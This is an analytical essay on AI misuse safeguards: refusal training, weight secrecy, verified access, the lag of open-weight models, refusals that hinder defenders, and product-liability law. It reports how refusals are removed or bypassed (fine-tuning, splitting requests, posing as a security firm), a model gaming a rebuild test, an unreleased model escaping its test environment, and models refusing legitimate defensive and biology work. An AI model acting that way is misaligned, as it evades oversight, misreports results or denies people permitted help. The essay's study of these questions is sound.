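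The refusal rate hardly matters in a worst-case test, because the developer assumes that refusals will be removed and measures what the model can do without them. If the model can do nothing dangerous even then, it matters little for security that a hobbyist can remove the refusals in an afternoon. But if the altered model could help someone build a weapon, a 99% refusal rate in the original does not justify publishing it. Dombrowski and colleagues applied the same reasoning when they measured the safety gap, but a full worst-case test also teaches the model new skills and gives it tools, as a serious attacker would. These additions are especially important when testing filtered models, which may look harmless until someone connects them to a search engine.

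The release is permanent, but the test result can go out of date because attackers may later have better data, tools and methods than the developer had. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, argues that agents which are good at coding can already do the fine-tuning needed to recover some filtered capabilities. An attacker who lacks the skill to retrain a model may soon be able to delegate the job to an agent.

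Comparing each new model only with those already public can also let danger accumulate, because a release that is slightly more dangerous than the last still moves the standard for the next one. Ten successive releases that each added 5% to some measure of danger would raise it by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A fixed limit on capability avoids this, but a developer that holds to one may have to withhold a model that adds little to what competitors have published.

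Worst-case testing protects people only when the developer acts on a bad result. Legitimate users lose nothing if the model passes, but if it fails, they lose the open version and the developer must protect the weights instead.

### Keeping the weights secret

Keeping the weights secret comes close to meeting Microsoft's definition of a security boundary. The developer can define the goal as preventing outsiders from copying or changing the weights. Ordinary access controls enforce this, and rewording a request doesn't affect them. If a researcher finds a way past the controls, the developer can fix the flaw.

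If a model's weights are stolen, however, a patch cannot retrieve them, and the boundary still protects the next model but not the stolen copy. How many attackers the boundary stops depends on how much the developer spends and which of RAND's levels of attacker capacity the developer has prepared for. It does not keep out an employee who is allowed to copy the weights.

Keeping the weights secret also protects only against people who need them. It doesn't stop an attacker from using a jailbreak or a fine-tuning service, or a competitor from publishing an equally capable model.

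Keeping a model's weights secret for security means that legitimate users can't run the model on their own machines, study how it works inside or keep using it after the developer withdraws it. It also gives up the wider distribution of power that O'Brien and colleagues count among the benefits of open weights.

### Checking who the user is

Refusals are based on what a user writes. Verified access provides better evidence about the user, because the developer checks their identity and employer before giving their account stronger capabilities. GovAI wants developers of powerful biological models to adopt these checks because it doesn't think data filtering can withstand capable coding agents.

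Whether this is a boundary depends on where the check happens. If the server checks an account's permissions before connecting it to a stronger model, it works much as the Windows kernel does when it checks permissions before opening a file for a program. If one model serves everyone and decides from the conversation whom to trust, the check is just another refusal. The boundary is firmest when the public version lacks the dangerous ability. Maiwald and colleagues describe a way to produce such a pair of models. Developers confine the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training, then delete that part from the public version.

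Verification should stop casual misusers, people who copy published jailbreaks, and skilled attackers who can't obtain credentials. It is weaker against someone who steals an approved account. It also cannot detect an approved researcher's bad intentions, though usage records may help trace the researcher.

Verification could help honest specialists, because it lets a developer be less cautious with them. Under the earlier rule for refusals, if checks cut the malicious share of people asking a question from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a model could accept about 100 times as much possible harm for the same benefit to an honest person.

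bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) illustrates a current problem with treating every user as a stranger. A researcher asked several models about a laboratory method for removing human DNA from patients' samples, which makes it easier to identify the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models all answered, and a molecular biologist rated two of the open-weight answers above Opus 5's. This was only one question with one judge, but it shows how a strict safeguard can lead an honest biologist to use a model with fewer protections. Verification would help that biologist more than it would help a student or an amateur without an institution to vouch for them.

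### Can an agent rebuild what a developer withholds?

Restricting access to a tool achieves little if outsiders can cheaply build their own. In October 2026, AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that a developer may publish only part of a tool's method to limit misuse, but this precaution fails if an agent can work out the rest.

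*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four agents could rebuild each tool from its training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing it. The agents had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access. The researchers scored one function of each rebuilt tool against the original, with 100% meaning equal performance.

| Tool | Available to the public? | Result with the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
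|---|---|---|---|
| A tool for designing molecules (name withheld) | No | All four agents averaged 99% to 101% | $13 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | Yes | From 77% to 110%, depending on the agent | $19 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | Yes | No clear success | $31 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% on RFdiffusion3 by returning known protein structures instead of building a tool that generates new ones. The best honest attempt scored 60%, but its proteins covered an unnaturally narrow range. Twelve hours may have been too short, since the original training code also failed to produce a working tool in that time.

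Of the three tools, only the molecule designer was restricted, and it was also the simplest. Its score measured whether its molecules were chemically valid, not whether they would do anything useful or dangerous. The agents may also have remembered parts of the public tools from training, although the testers found little sign of this for the restricted one. The results therefore show that agents can cheaply copy a function of a simple restricted tool, not that they can rebuild the most dangerous ones.

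Muthupandiyan and colleagues also tried Claude Fable 5, which refused the work. An attacker could have used any of the four agents that accepted it, two of which were open-weight models.

Rebuilding the tool gives the attacker in the earlier model a third option. If rebuilding costs r, the attacker succeeds when his budget covers the smallest of h, m and r, so stricter identity checks stop helping once r is the smallest.

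One way to keep r high is to control the data. The agents in the test received ready-made data, but a real attacker would have to find it. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from a particular virus family to predict it well, and learned little about it from other families. Restricting new datasets on dangerous viruses could therefore protect more than restricting the code, while inconveniencing only the researchers who work on those viruses. But nobody can withdraw data that is already public, and GovAI cautions that biological models may not need new data to develop some harmful capabilities.

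## Do refusals still reduce harm when altered models are freely available?

Refusals still reduce harm when altered models are freely available, mainly because many people who are refused never look for another model. Refusals do much less to stop serious attackers, who may have to wait only a few months for an open-weight model with the same abilities.

Specialists disagree about how much those months matter. Some argue that strong safeguards provide valuable time, because the open-weight models that attackers can alter are weaker than the best hosted ones. Others think capable attackers switch to a different model, so refusals hardly affect them. Some security professionals complain that refusals hinder defenders more than attackers.

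### How far behind are open-weight models?

How long refusals can delay harm depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put their lag behind frontier models in cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Writing for the research group Epoch AI in October, Lee and Barry (2026) put the lag at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

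Gaps in general ability were shorter. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the gap averaged four months over the period from January to May. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the gap in December was about three months.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it had few networks to test on.

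Open-weight models seem to lag further in hacking than in general ability. By Raschka's count, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out in July. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it significantly below the latest closed models in hacking.

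The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training one model on another's outputs, may partly explain the gap. If so, refusals could slow competitors as well as users, because a closed model that declines to write attack code gives competitors fewer examples to copy. This is speculative, however, and the gap varies between hacking tasks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5, then about two months old, at finding known software flaws. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find such flaws.

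The figures also differ because researchers count to different dates. Raschka counts from the date a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed.

The same adjustment brings the two cybersecurity estimates closer together. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, score GLM-5.3 at 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 7 months counts from those releases to mid-October. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, when the gap was about 4 to 6 months, close to AISI's figure. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

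The gap on the day of release is the better measure of how long a hosted model's safeguards can delay attackers, because that is the first day they can download an equally capable model.

### What a few months are worth

AISI argues that the gap gives defenders time to prepare. If they can use the best closed models while attackers can't, they can find and repair flaws before the same abilities become available without safeguards.

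Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the clearest attempt to use such a period. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. However, that figure counts vulnerabilities found, and users are not protected until they have the fixes. GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities, arrived within five months of the limited release.

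Suppose the gap lasts L months, defenders find flaws at a steady rate, and each repair takes f months to reach users. When attackers get an equally capable model, users are protected only against flaws that defenders found in the first L − f months. If repairs take two months, a seven-month gap protects users against five months' worth of discoveries, but a four-month gap protects them against only two. Shortening the gap by 43% therefore reduces the benefit by 60%.

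Published security fixes can also help attackers find flaws. In a controlled test, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, 2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Defenders who find thousands of flaws therefore need to deliver the fixes quickly, or the fixes may help attackers.

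A delay also postpones a fall in the price of attacks. At the prices AISI compared, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about three-quarters of the time. Repetition doesn't help with a step the model can't do at all, and DeepSeek was well behind Opus in these attacks, but a weaker model can still be dangerous when each attempt costs about a dollar.

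Refusals account for very little of the delay in the Mythos case, because Anthropic kept the model from the public and most attackers never had a chance to ask it anything. When a developer offers a model to everyone, refusals and classifiers delay only people who can't get past them. AISI's testers needed six hours to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards on cybersecurity requests. Those safeguards would delay an equally skilled attacker by hours, plus any time the developer gained by detecting the attack and closing the account. Someone who can't devise a jailbreak or get one from someone else might be delayed by the full four to seven months.

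This follows from the earlier point that people take the easiest route to an answer. It also means the argument for gaining time is strongest for a hosted model with several good safeguards, and weak for one that relies on refusal training alone.

Even a temporary delay is useful. If each new ability reaches defenders five months before it reaches attackers, defenders keep a five-month lead. But a developer of open-weight models can shorten that lead at any time, and defenders cannot count on much notice. Z.ai, for example, held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards.

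### Do serious attackers switch models?

The case against relying on refusals is that attackers have too many alternatives. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) says he thinks governments cannot restrict powerful hacking abilities to people with good intentions. He reads a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that governments have come to believe this too.

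Criminals may not need the best model either. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. A moderately capable agent could still help at many stages, from breaking into a network to spreading through it. If criminals run the agent themselves, no developer can watch them or cut off their access. On this view, the four to seven months matter only to criminals whose plans need the newest abilities.

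Some open-weight models rarely refuse hacking tasks even when unaltered. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given by the non-profit SaferAI. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. People who use these models for hacking may not need an altered copy.

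Attackers can also use a strong model and a weak one together, as Brown and colleagues did when they split harmful questions into innocent-looking parts. This weakens the argument that refusals delay attackers, because attackers can use some of a new model's ability immediately instead of waiting for an open-weight equivalent.

Serious attackers could switch to altered models, but some have used hosted models despite the refusals. Saxe cites two Anthropic reports in which hackers used Claude to carry out much of an intrusion. One describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. The operators got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for a security company and dividing the attack into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic then closed the accounts it had identified.

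That case supports parts of both views. Capable attackers took the trouble to deceive a hosted model, so the alternatives can't have seemed equally good to them at the time. But refusals didn't stop them, and Anthropic discovered the campaign because it could monitor its own service. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, so the same group might use one instead today.

Reports like these can't show how common switching is. Developers see only their own users, so the reports include no one who worked entirely on a private model. Suppose 100 groups are misusing AI, 40 on a developer's service and 60 on private models, and the developer detects 20 of the 40. It would report the same 20 cases if 600 groups were using private models.

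The developer also can't see what people do after it bans them. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, writes that state-sponsored hackers "simply moved their research" to private models after losing access to hosted ones, but he gives no source. The claim is plausible because a state has the money and skill to run its own model. But a banned group could also open new accounts, use another company's service or work without AI for a while, and the developer's records would look the same in each case.

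### What refusals cost defenders

Bianco works for Cisco Talos, the threat research group of a company that sells security products, so his employer has a commercial interest in the subject. His main argument is about the "safety penalty", the work defenders lose when a model refuses to help. An analyst may ask a model to unscramble malicious software or explain how an attack works. These are ordinary parts of the job, but the model may refuse because an attacker could make the same request. The analyst then has to do the work by hand, perhaps while an intruder is still in the network.

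His main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails for the test. Hugging Face asked its usual hosted model to help investigate, but it refused. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, which did the analysis, but switching delayed the company's response.

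The incident is good evidence that refusals can obstruct urgent defensive work, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Bianco doesn't say how long the delay lasted. Hugging Face had an unusual advantage because it runs open-weight models as part of its business. A hospital or a small manufacturer might have had no other model ready.

Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback. The fallback may matter more. Suppose a model refuses five of 100 requests during an incident. If switching to another model takes two minutes each time, the team loses ten minutes. If an analyst has to spend four hours on each refused task instead, the team loses 20 hours at the same refusal rate.

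A fallback model is also weaker. In October, the best closed models scored 171 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 160 for GLM-5.3. A defender who switches gets roughly what an attacker can download and loses the advantage that the best closed models are supposed to provide. Bianco considers this loss small because open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If he is right, defenders lose little by switching, but refusals also provide little protection. The more the gap matters, the more defenders lose and the more refusals withhold from attackers who can't get past them.

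Refusals still hinder some attackers. Someone who already runs a capable private model can avoid them, but someone who wants the newest hosted model must find a jailbreak, risk losing accounts and perhaps split a job into parts. Defenders, however, can't always use the same tricks, because an employee who jailbreaks a supplier's model at work may break the supplier's terms and lose the company's account during an emergency.

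Few studies have yet measured refusals of defensive work. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, discussed earlier, suggests that telling the model one is authorised is a poor remedy, but it doesn't measure how many hours security teams lose or how many attacks succeed because of these refusals.

Developers can reduce the penalty by checking who their customers are. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI also made its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive in June 2026.

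Such arrangements help only those who qualify. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an alternative to restricted models like Mythos, and argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools. The concern is reasonable, though Z.ai has a product to promote. Volunteers who maintain a widely used program may need the best tools as much as a bank does, and have far more trouble proving who they are.

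### What evidence would settle the disagreement

The release of GLM-5.3 offers one test of whether hosted models' safeguards delay attacks. If they do, attacks that need GLM-5.3's level of skill should have been uncommon between April and August 2026, when only closed models had it, and become more common after Z.ai published the weights. A rise in September alone would prove little, because investigators would have to account for attacks that victims discovered months later and for other tools that improved over the same period.

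Researchers could test whether attackers switch to altered models by looking at what happens after a developer strengthens its safeguards on a known date. If attackers mostly switch, the developer should see less misuse of its own service while the total number of attacks stays about the same. Counting that total requires evidence from outside the developer, such as traces left on victims' computers, servers that police have seized, and conversations among criminals.

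The burden on defenders would be easier to measure. Researchers could randomly give security teams a refusing or a permissive version of the same model and time how long they took to contain a simulated attack. Other teams would play the attackers under the same two conditions. Both sides should be free to use open-weight models, as they are in real life. If refusals slowed the defenders by two hours and the attackers by ten minutes, Bianco would have a strong case.

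### Cyber, biological and personal harms

Whether refusals still reduce harm probably depends on the type of harm. In cybersecurity, a delay of a few months can be valuable because defenders can use it to repair software. But attackers and defenders ask for much the same help, so refusals also block more legitimate work here than in most subjects. The best arrangement is probably to give verified defenders early access to the strongest models while keeping strict safeguards for everyone else.

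A few months' delay helps defenders less in biology than in software. A software company can release a fix in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer. The delay still prevents any attacks that would have happened in the meantime. Few honest people make the most dangerous requests, so refusing them does little harm and is worthwhile even if it prevents only a few attacks.

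It is less clear how long the delay lasts in biology. AISI warns that its cybersecurity results are not evidence about other abilities. By early 2024, leading models had overtaken biologists with PhDs on AISI's open-ended questions. Open-weight models were four to eight months behind in general ability by late 2025, so they have probably overtaken those biologists too. If so, a hosted model that refuses can withhold only the help that open-weight models can't give.

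The gap between open and closed models hardly matters for personal harms, such as threatening messages or sexualised images of a former partner. These harms don't require the newest abilities, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the best models within a year. If a closed model refuses, a persistent stalker can use one of those instead.

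Most people who might do this kind of harm are less persistent, as the large number of images made with Grok suggested, so a refusal can prevent the harm even when a free alternative exists. That protection depends on the alternative taking some effort to find and use. The companies now selling access to altered models presumably want them to become as familiar and convenient as the main chatbots. If that happened, refusals would prevent much less of this harm.

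## When would refusal training count as reasonable care in law?

Refusal training would probably count as reasonable care towards people who use a model normally. It would count for much less if someone had removed the refusals, because a court would then ask what else the developer could have done. Both predictions are based on analogies, mostly with cases about factory machines and cigarette lighters.

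### Negligence and defect

In American law, someone injured by a product can sue its maker for compensation. State law governs most of these suits, so the rules vary by state. Judges have made many of these rules case by case. The plaintiff usually argues negligence, strict liability or both.

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the maker took less care than a reasonable company would have taken, and that this caused the injury. Under strict liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if the company was careful. A product may be defective because of a mistake in manufacturing, an improper design or inadequate warnings (*Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co*, New York Court of Appeals, 1980). A failed refusal looks most like a design defect, since every copy of a model has the weights its developer meant it to have.

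Courts use two main tests for a defective design. The Illinois Supreme Court set out both in *Calles v. Scripto-Tokai Corporation* (2007), a case about a lighter:

- Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect.
- Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if the danger outweighs the benefits of designing the product that way.

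Courts added the risk-utility test because buyers often don't know how safe a product could be. Courts applying the test usually look for a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the maker could have produced at an acceptable cost and that would have prevented or reduced the harm.

Both tests work fairly well for ordinary users of a chatbot. Most people would not expect a chatbot to give a suicidal teenager a method of suicide, and if one did, a plaintiff could point to competing models that refuse. The tests are harder to use against a developer whose model someone else has altered. A person who removes a model's refusals expects it to comply, so the model meets his expectations when it does. His victim would have to identify an alternative design whose refusals survive alteration, and researchers have not yet built a reliable one. The victim might do better to argue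 that the developer should have filtered the training data or kept the weights private.

### Hand's formula

How much care is reasonable? The best-known answer comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose and sunk while nobody was aboard to look after it, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone there. Hand reasoned that an owner must take a precaution if

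B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. A precaution seldom removes a risk completely, so B should really be compared with the part of P × L that the precaution would prevent.

Suppose a hosted chatbot has ten million users and, without refusals, one in 100,000 would suffer serious harm each year because of an answer. With an average loss of $500,000, the expected harm is $50 million a year. If refusal training prevents 80% of it, the benefit is $40 million. If the training costs $5 million a year and wrongful refusals cost honest users another $10 million, the total burden is $15 million. That is well below the benefit, so a developer that skipped refusal training would be negligent.

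Suppose that the developer publishes the weights, and that each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that somebody will use them to cause $10 billion of damage. P × L is then $10 million. Anyone planning such an attack can cheaply remove the refusals, so suppose that refusal training prevents only 1% of the expected harm, or $100,000. It still costs $5 million, so on these figures the developer does not owe it, even though its cost is less than P × L. The table compares refusal training with two other precautions, again using invented figures.

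| Precaution | Share of harm prevented | Harm prevented per year | Burden per year | Owed under the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1% | $0.1 million | $5 million | No |
| Filtering the training data | 40% | $4 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Withholding the weights | 90% | $9 million | $30 million in lost research and business use | No |

If the possible loss were $100 billion, withholding the weights would prevent $90 million of expected harm, and reasonable care would require the developer to do that too. Refusal training would prevent $1 million of expected harm and would still fail the test.

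The developer will probably have trained the model to refuse anyway, for the sake of ordinary users, and has no reason to undo that training before publishing the weights. But if the developer were sued over an attack that used an altered version of the model, citing the model's refusal rate wouldn't rebut the argument that the developer should have used filtering.

The result depends heavily on P, which nobody knows for a rare catastrophe. If the chance were one in 10,000, filtering would prevent only $400,000 of expected harm and would no longer be worth its cost. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, and courts often state the same idea in words. The New York Court of Appeals, for example, describes the test for a defective design as balancing the likelihood of harm against the burden of preventing it.

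### Does it help that other developers do the same?

A developer might reply that it trained its model to refuse, just as its competitors did. Judge Learned Hand rejected this kind of argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast, and neither had a working radio receiver to pick up the weather warnings. Tug owners did not generally supply receivers, but the court still held these owners responsible, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful and affordable device.

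Common practice is still evidence of reasonable care. A developer that released a chatbot with no refusal training would struggle to explain why it had left out something its competitors consider basic. But the defence that nobody else does more is weak if a better precaution is available at a reasonable cost. In 2025, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all seemed to skip testing their open-weight models with the safeguards removed, but that would not prove that skipping the test was reasonable.

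### Foreseeable misuse and the child-resistant lighter

Makers must also plan for some uses they never intended. The New York Court of Appeals gives the example of a screwdriver, whose maker should foresee that people will use it to prise lids off cans. The cases on lighters apply the idea to a person who should not have been using the product.

In March 1998 a three-year-old girl in Illinois started a fire with a utility lighter called the Aim N Flame, and her twin sister died. Their mother knew the danger and kept these lighters on the top shelf of a kitchen cabinet. She argued that the lighter should have had a child-resistant mechanism. Later in 1998 the regulator estimated that such a mechanism would cost 40 cents a unit.

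The court in *Calles v. Scripto-Tokai Corporation* treated the child as a reasonably foreseeable user of a lighter meant for adults. The mother lost under the consumer-expectations test, because an ordinary adult expects a lighter to make a flame and knows what may happen if a child gets hold of it. But the court refused to exempt simple, obviously dangerous products from the risk-utility test. In a separate opinion, Justice Karmeier agreed that a trial was needed on whether a feasible safer design existed and whether the maker had used reasonable care.

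In 1994, a federal appeals court had reached a different result in a case about a four-year-old who started a fatal fire with a Bic lighter. The maker won, partly because the majority, in an opinion by Judge Manion, found the words "keep out of reach of children" an adequate warning. The court also expected Illinois to exempt simple products from the risk-utility test, but the Illinois Supreme Court later declined to do so.

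The US regulator did a calculation much like Hand's when it required cigarette lighters to be child-resistant. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1210.5 Findings* (2012), fires started by children playing with lighters cost the public about $385 million a year. The rule would cost about $90 million a year and bring benefits of $205 million to $270 million, so it was worthwhile even though it would leave much of the harm in place.

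The standard requires that at least 85% of the children who try to operate a lighter in a prescribed test fail. The regulator rejected an 80% threshold because it would lose too much safety for the money saved, and a 90% threshold because many firms could not meet it. It also recognised that a stiffer mechanism might lead some adults to go back to matches, which would undo part of the benefit. Wrongful refusals carry a similar risk, since they may send honest users to a model with fewer safeguards.

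A child-resistant lighter is a reasonable precaution because it is meant to stop children, even though an adult arsonist can work it easily. By the same reasoning, refusal training can be reasonable care against casual misuse even though skilled attackers get past it. The comparison is less favourable to refusal training once altered models circulate. The Consumer Product Safety Commission also requires that a lighter's child-resistant mechanism "cannot be easily overridden or undone". An ordinary user can't strip the refusals out of a model, just as a child can't take the mechanism apart, but the user may be able to download a copy from which someone else has removed them.

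Foreseeability is rarely hard to prove when a company keeps records. In the Aim N Flame case, the plaintiff used the maker's admission that it had faced 25 similar lawsuits between 1996 and 2000. Reports of jailbreaks could likewise help prove that misuse of a model was foreseeable. But the lighter cases involved a child too young to understand what she was doing, and American courts are generally slower to blame a maker for an adult's deliberate crime.

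### When somebody removes the guard

Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked at a New York plastics factory for about three weeks when a moulding machine crushed his hand in 1971. The machine had a safety gate that covered the moulds, and it could not run while the gate was open. His employer had cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window to mould beads onto a continuous cord, and Robinson's hand went through the hole.

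The maker, Reed-Prentice, knew what its customer was doing because its staff had seen holes in earlier machines. It complained to the factory in writing but refused to change the design. A jury put 40% of the liability on Reed-Prentice, but the New York Court of Appeals overturned that verdict. It held that a maker must supply a product that is safe when sold, and is not responsible if someone else then deliberately destroys a key safety feature, however foreseeable the change was. In dissent, Judge Fuchsberg compared the sale to handing a loaded gun to a child, and pointed out that a $200 control or a gate costing $400 to $500 would have made the $28,000 machine safe for making beads.

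Six years later, in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986), the same court, the New York Court of Appeals, considered a forklift with a removable overhead guard. A roll of paper had fallen on a worker who was using the forklift without the guard. The judges let the case go to trial because there was evidence that the forklift was "purposefully manufactured to permit its use without the safety guard". They held that a jury could consider whether the design was reasonably safe, but did not decide that the maker was liable.

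The New York Court of Appeals held in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998) that a maker may still have to warn people about using an altered product, even when the alteration rules out a claim about the design. Luis Liriano, also 17, lost his hand and part of his forearm in a supermarket's meat grinder in 1993, after his employer had removed the guard that the maker, Hobart, had riveted to it. Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, recount that the jury put 5% of the liability on Hobart and 95% on the employer, and that a partial retrial made Liriano responsible for a third. A federal appeals court then upheld the warning claim, reasoning that even if the danger was obvious, a label could have told workers that a guard existed.

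Bowbeer and Killoran object that the ruling encourages manufacturers to cover products with warnings about obvious hazards, and that Liriano couldn't read English. Bowbeer was a lawyer for the manufacturer 3M, but the objection about language is a good one, because a warning helps only people who can read it and are willing to follow it.

### Which case does an open-weight release resemble?

None of these cases involved software, so they apply only by analogy, and other states have different rules. A developer would naturally compare itself to Reed-Prentice, arguing that it released a model whose refusals worked and that someone else deliberately removed them. Under the New York rule, it would not matter that the developer could foresee the removal.

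The comparison with the moulding machine has two weaknesses. First, an accident like Robinson's was impossible while the machine's gate was intact, but an intact refusal prevents much less because a simple jailbreak works on many open-weight models. Second, to use this defence, a maker must first show that its product was not defective when sold.

The second weakness is that the factory was not supposed to alter the gate, whereas developers publish weights partly so that other people can change them. This makes a release more like the forklift, especially when a developer publishes a base model alongside the chat version, as Meta did with Llama 2, because refusal training is then optional. A chat model published alone falls between the two cases, because its refusals are easy to remove but were not designed to be removed.

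A later New York case fits accidental damage better. A farmer's machine for digging post holes had a plastic shield over its rotating shaft. The shield broke repeatedly in ordinary work, and the farmer eventually removed it without replacing it, though a new one cost $40. The machine later caught a 16-year-old girl's jacket and severed her arm. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), the New York Court of Appeals upheld an award of about $8.8 million, with 67% of the liability on the companies that made and sold the machine. The makers could not use the shield's removal as a defence if the shield itself was badly designed.

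A law firm that weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless contracts is more like this farmer than like Robinson's employer. The safeguard failed during a use that the developer had encouraged, and the firm did not set out to defeat it. The plaintiff's engineer in the digger case also proposed a guard whose removal would stop the machine from working. SEAM, a training method meant to resist tampering, has a similar aim, but it is not yet reliable enough for a plaintiff to offer as a proven alternative.

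A developer could easily meet the duty to warn by telling customers that fine-tuning may weaken refusals and that they should test the model again afterwards. This warning would help the law firm, but not the victim of a criminal who wanted to remove the refusals.

In all four New York cases, the injured person was working at the machine. Someone attacked with the help of an altered model was not using the model, and a deliberate crime comes between the developer's decision and the injury. Both facts favour the developer, whichever machine the model most resembles.

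The New York defence covers changes made after a product leaves its maker's possession and control, which a hosted model never does. A company that sells fine-tuning and then runs the altered model on its own servers would therefore find the defence hard to use.

### The European Union's directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) bases liability on whether a product is defective, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product whether people download it or use it over the internet, and a company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

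Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to earlier ones. An older model could come under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it.

Reasonably foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. But the directive's introductory text describes reasonably foreseeable use as use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A teenager who asks a chatbot about dangerous drugs to take at a party might not meet that description if the drugs are illegal, though the reference to children supports including the teenager. A poisoner's use would almost certainly not meet it.

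This doesn't settle the case of the poisoner's victim, because another person's contribution to the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. The directive's example is an attacker who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. The dispute would therefore be over whether a refusal that is so easy to bypass makes the model less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

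#### Modified models

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. The developer of an open-weight model would argue that removing the refusals created the defect, while the victim would argue that refusals anyone could remove were defective from the start. This dispute would resemble the one over the plastic shield. The developer could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness, because researchers have published on it since 2023.

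Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, also becomes a manufacturer. A company that sold access to an altered model in Europe could therefore itself be liable. Where no other safety rules define a substantial modification, the change must both alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and create or increase a hazard.

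Oddly, if a careful developer's risk assessment foresaw that people would remove the refusals, someone who did so could use the first condition to argue that the change was not a "substantial modification" and that he was not a manufacturer. A court might well reject that reading, but the wording does not rule it out.

The developer of a hosted model is less able to avoid liability by blaming later changes. It remains liable for defects in software within its control, including defects caused by a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. The directive's introductory text would probably excuse the developer of an open-weight model whose users did not install a corrected version, because the developer does not control installation.

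#### Free and open-source models

The European Union exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who uploads a model without charge would normally be exempt, and in principle so would a non-profit. But free supply can also be commercial. If a company published weights to attract customers to its paid services, a court would have to decide whether the exemption applied.

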